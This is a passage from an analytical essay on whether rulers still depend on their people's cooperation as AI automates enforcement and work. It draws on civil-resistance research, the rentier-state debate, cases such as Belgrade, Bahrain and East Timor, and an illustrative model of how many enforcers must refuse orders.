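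Only about half of the successful nonviolent campaigns involved defections by security forces. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that in many of the 1989 revolutions in Europe, officials and other civilians changed sides while the security forces did not. A ruler can therefore fall after losing the cooperation of civilians, even if the security forces do not defect.

The data cannot show whether the defection or the collapse came first. Each campaign appears once, in the year it peaked, so soldiers who deserted because the government was already falling look the same as soldiers whose desertion brought it down. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their design does not establish causes. They had expected nonviolent campaigns to provoke more defections than violent ones, but found no significant difference.

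Critics have also questioned which campaigns the dataset includes and how the researchers classified them. If the police break up a movement in its first week, it never becomes a campaign, so the dataset probably leaves out many nonviolent failures. The political scientist Alexei Anisin objected that researchers overlook violence within supposedly nonviolent campaigns. *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance*, a reply that disputes parts of his critique, agrees that such violence needs more attention. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, counted a violent fringe in about 40 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns.

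Crabtree and Holbein make the harshest criticism in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (2026). They re-examined the 2011 book that grew out of the original article and concluded that it misreported some results in ways that made the data appear to support civil resistance when they did not.

The dependence premise requires only that rulers fall when enough of their own people stop obeying. It does not require nonviolence to work better than violence, though activists have good reason to care whether it does. The uncertainty about timing is the more serious problem for the premise, and single cases can help because they show the order of events.

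### Belgrade and Bahrain

In October 2000, Serbs from all over the country converged on Belgrade after President Slobodan Milošević tried to steal an election. The police were ordered to fire on the crowd while his government was still in power, but they did nothing. They pretended not to have heard the order, according to Chenoweth's *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* (2025). Activists listening on stolen police radios heard it, saw that nobody was shooting and realized they had won. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) reports that officers later gave reasons such as thinking they had seen a friend or cousin in the crowd.

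Bahrain's forces stayed loyal to its rulers during the 2011 protests. Chenoweth found that governments have almost always given way once 3.5 per cent of the population joins a campaign at its peak, but Bahrain's protesters passed that mark and still lost. The Sunni monarchy had recruited its police and army largely from Sunnis, many of them foreigners, and Saudi Arabia also sent troops. Most of the protesters belonged to the Shia majority, so few of the armed men were likely to have relatives among them.

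Chenoweth thinks many governments have learned from cases like Serbia. These governments warn recruits that protesters will try to put a carnation in the barrel of their gun and that foreign enemies are behind it. They pay their inner circle in advance, purge officers whose loyalty they doubt, and divide their forces so that one unit can defect without the others following. Sometimes they leave the worst violence to men in plain clothes or to mercenaries. A government would have no reason to take these precautions if it did not depend on its forces.

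Campaigns now fail more often. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 65 per cent of the time in the 1990s. Between 2010 and 2019, they succeeded less than 34 per cent of the time, and armed campaigns 8 per cent. In 2020, Chenoweth attributed this decline mainly to changes in the movements themselves. At its peak, the average campaign involved 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s and 1.3 per cent after 2010. Organizers were relying on demonstrations, which are easy to call online, and neglecting strikes, which do a government more harm. More than half of the nonviolent movements had violent fringes.

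By 2025, Chenoweth gave more weight to government actions as an explanation, because armed revolts and campaigns for only reform were also failing more often. Both explanations are plausible, and small movements may partly result from skilful repression. The decline counts against the idea that a ruler needs the cooperation of most of the population, but it does not suggest that a ruler can do without loyal police.

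### Rulers who live on oil

Some governments already need their people less because they live on oil revenue. In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy used the term "rentier states" for countries that live largely on payments from abroad, as Iran did on its oil. If the dependence premise is right about taxpayers, such governments should find it easier to ignore their citizens.

Michael Ross, an American political scientist, tested this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He found that countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, and not only in the Middle East. He also found some support for three explanations. Oil money lets a government keep taxes low and hand out favours, it pays for larger security forces, and it can make a country rich without moving people into the jobs and schools where they learn to organize.

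Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disagreed in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Comparing an oil state with a country that has no oil can mislead, because the two may have differed long before oil production began. They instead followed each country over many decades and found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they relied more on oil or minerals. In some tests, countries became more democratic.

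Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil began to hinder democracy only after the 1970s, when governments took over the industry from foreign companies and kept most of the profits. Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes added in *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (2015) that oil income protects dictators mainly against rival autocrats, and that it raises military spending, which may deter coups. On this evidence, oil helps some rulers stay in office, but it is much less clear that it does so by freeing them from depending on taxpayers.

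The comparison with AI holds best for income, since a government could also live on taxes from AI companies. If Andersen and Ross are right, much would then depend on whether the government or the companies controlled the profits. When the money arrives may matter too, since Norway had been a democracy for decades before it found oil and remained one afterward.

Oil is a poor comparison for AI on enforcement, because oil revenue can pay police but not replace them, and AI might do both. Kuwait's government spends much of its oil money on jobs for citizens, which suggests that it still wants their support. The history of oil states could therefore lead us to underestimate what happens when a ruler needs neither citizens' taxes nor human police.

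Oil revenue had made the shah of Iran's government less dependent on ordinary taxpayers but more dependent on the workers who extracted the oil. In the autumn of 1978, striking oil workers cut production from nearly six million barrels a day to well under two million, and the shah left the country in January 1979.

### How many people have to refuse

A simple calculation shows how automation could produce the same shift among a ruler's enforcers. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose a security service carries out 1,000 patrols a day, and the ruler needs at least 600 of them to stay in control. Let *a* be the share of patrols that machines carry out, *r* the share of human staff who refuse orders, and *c* the share of the service's capacity that the ruler needs, here 0.6. The machines always go out, so the share of patrols that still takes place is

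*a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) = 1 − (1 − *a*)*r*

The ruler fails when this falls below *c*, which means when

*r* > (1 − *c*) / (1 − *a*)

| Automated share (*a*) | Patrols by machines | Patrols by people | Share of staff who must refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | more than 40% |
| 0.3 | 300 | 700 | more than 57% |
| 0.5 | 500 | 500 | more than 80% |
| 0.6 | 600 | 400 | no refusal is enough |

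The ruler can spare 400 patrols in every row. Automation makes refusal harder because fewer patrols depend on people. It may also make refusal less likely, since a ruler who dismisses half the staff will presumably keep the more loyal half.

Ordinary citizens affect the result through *c*. If people fill every town's squares at once, the ruler might need 900 patrols instead of 600. Then even with 60 per cent of the patrols automated, the ruler fails if more than 25 per cent of the remaining staff refuse. Large crowds would still matter in a heavily automated state, but only while the state needed people for some of the work and some of those people were willing to refuse.

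The formula also assumes that people who refuse go home, but in Budapest they changed sides and took their weapons with them. If every patrol that changes sides also cancels out a loyal one, the ruler loses two patrols for each refusal, and the refusal thresholds halve. With no automation, refusal by just over 20 per cent would then be enough, and refusal would become useless only when machines did 80 per cent of the work.

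So far the machines in this example have needed nobody to run them. Suppose instead that 50 operators repair them and load their orders, and that the machines stop if the operators do. If the operators refuse, only the human patrols remain, a share of 1 − *a*. With *c* at 0.6, that is too few whenever *a* is above 0.4. At *a* = 0.6, the patrol staff can no longer bring the ruler down, but the 50 operators can, because even if all 400 human patrols went out, the ruler would still be 200 short.

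*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* acknowledges that autonomous forces will still require maintenance, supply chains and organization. But it predicts that fewer people would be able to constrain a government with such forces by refusing to cooperate. A ruler could also make the operators less dangerous by having five teams that can each run the machines alone, since the machines would then stop only if all five refused. Fifty people are easier to vet, pay and watch than thousands, though they may also find it easier to agree on a plan.

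The operators' leverage would help everyone else only if the operators cared what everyone else thought. The police in Belgrade could see the people they had orders to shoot, while an operator might work in another city or country and see a map instead.

### People whose strikes stop nothing

According to the effect premise, people whose joint action no longer affects their rulers lose the ability to act in concert. The essay *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us* imagines a future in which AI drives the trucks and runs the factories, while most people still work, but as therapists, personal chefs and craft brewers. It says that nothing would happen if all the world's podcasters went on strike.

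The essay proposes that a group has a say in politics only if it can coordinate and has leverage, meaning the ability to use violence or to withhold work that others need. Medieval peasants grew all the food but were too scattered and illiterate to coordinate. Industrial workers had leverage and could coordinate. After AI, people might be in constant touch with one another but no longer do work that others need.

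In Arendt's terms, the ability to coordinate is close to power itself, and a group can have that ability with or without leverage. The essay's podcasters can still call a strike together. The essay argues that people would eventually lose the ability to coordinate, but because of AI surveillance rather than a lack of leverage.

Some evidence suggests that people stop acting together when they are no longer needed. The best-known comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill closed around 1930, leaving most families without work. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied the village and expected people to use their free time to read more and be more active in politics. Instead, the villagers withdrew from clubs and parties and borrowed about half as many library books, although borrowing had become free. But they had also lost their income and daily routine. People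 who lost their jobs to AI but received a comfortable income might behave differently, and the study cannot show how.

Other people have organized without jobs. In Argentina in the late 1990s, unemployed workers had no employer to strike against, so they blocked highways instead. These *piqueteros* also ran soup kitchens and won work programmes from the government. An automated police force might have prevented the blockades, but the *piqueteros* had organized without any leverage from work.

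East Timor is a stronger case against the effect premise. Indonesia invaded it in 1975 and had destroyed most of the armed resistance by 1980. Stephan and Chenoweth put the deaths at nearly a third of the population. The government in Jakarta hardly depended on the Timorese, and a strike in Dili, the capital, would have harmed it little. Yet from 1988 a clandestine network that included many students organized protests in East Timor, in Indonesia and abroad.

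After Indonesian troops killed more than 200 people at a funeral procession in Dili in 1991, the network set out to win over people Jakarta did depend on. Its members learned Indonesian, studied at Indonesian universities and protested alongside Indonesian opponents of the dictator Suharto. In 1994, 29 Timorese and Indonesian demonstrators climbed into the American embassy in Jakarta and stayed for twelve days, attracting the media and embarrassing the Indonesian government. Suharto fell in 1998, and the next year almost 80 per cent of Timorese voters chose independence. Foreign pressure and Indonesia's economic crisis contributed heavily to these outcomes, but the Timorese had kept acting in concert for more than a decade before the vote.

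The effect premise therefore does not hold in general, although losing work may well make organizing harder. The Timorese succeeded partly because the government they opposed still needed the cooperation of Indonesians and foreign allies. If it had needed only machines, the Timorese could still have acted together, but they would have had no one to win over.

### Can AI help people organize?

AI could make acting together easier. Chenoweth describes a group that used an algorithm to search video from Russian polling stations in 2018 for unusual movements at the ballot box. The algorithm found hundreds of cases of ballot stuffing, in more footage than volunteers could have watched. Chenoweth also thinks AI could help movements test a plan before anyone takes a risk, and work out which of a ruler's supporters might be ready to change sides.

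*AI for Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian, 2026) reports on a December 2025 workshop of organizers, scholars and technologists. It describes AI newscasters that reported on repression in Venezuela during the government's 2024 crackdown. Organizers who had used chatbots to contact supporters were surprised that many people responded well even when they knew they were talking to a machine. The organizers suspected that people liked feeling heard.

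The participants agreed that AI could not replace personal relationships, and some feared that it would weaken them. People often become organizers by first doing dull work, such as calling supporters and taking notes. If AI does that work, a movement may have fewer experienced organizers in ten years. The definition premise applies to movements as well as to rulers, so a campaign that consisted mostly of chatbots would have little power in Arendt's sense, however many messages it sent.

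Social media helped movements gather huge crowds at short notice, but Chenoweth argues that the same movements were often worse at planning, negotiating and sustaining themselves. Nobody yet knows whether AI will serve movements better. In April 2026, Chenoweth and colleagues were still planning the first rigorous evaluation of the most promising tools, which was due that autumn and winter.

### Reasons it might not happen

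Rose Hadshar has warned that AI could concentrate power in very few hands, but she also sees a way it could spread power more widely. Many people now have a little leverage each but find it hard to use together. She told Qureshi that if AI made it easy for them to coordinate, the majority might become much more powerful than it has ever been. She added that a tool that helps citizens coordinate might also help people plan a coup. The outcome would probably depend on whether citizens used such tools while governments still needed their work, because better coordination would add little once citizens had nothing left to withhold.

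*When The Future Doesn't Need Us* lists several reasons why its prediction could fail. The most likely, according to the essay, is that institutions carry on out of habit and because everyone with influence prefers order to chaos. Pensioners already do little of the work that keeps a country running, yet the essay calls them the most powerful group in every Western country. They vote, and nobody has tried to stop them. This is good evidence that people can keep political influence without economic leverage, but weaker evidence about a country where almost nobody has such leverage, because pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day.

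AI may also remain poor at some kinds of work. Even a small amount of indispensable work can give workers a lot of leverage. The essay's example is France, where services make up about 80 per cent of the economy but strikes in the rest can still paralyse the country. On this view, a few dock workers and truck drivers protect the political influence of everyone else. As the essay acknowledges, this idea is hard to test, because if it is right, democracies will look healthy until machines can do the last of that work.

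A movement might also succeed without winning over the police. Harvard Magazine reports research by Chenoweth, Zoe Marks and Andrew Hocking in which campaigns with very few participants could set off a cascade of defections by targeting wavering members of the elite, such as business owners. An automated state would still have owners and investors, and some of them might have reasons to break with the ruler. But the ruler would need their support rather than the protesters', and they might want something quite different.

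Developers could also build refusal into the machines. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes designing AI agents that refuse to break the law, even on a government's orders. If the security service in the calculation used such machines, the ruler would again need people to carry out illegal orders. The proposal works only if the law still forbids what the ruler wants and the ruler cannot retrain the machines. In Belgrade each officer decided for himself whether to shoot. Thousands of copies of one model would probably all respond the same way, so a ruler who could change that model would not have to persuade anyone else.
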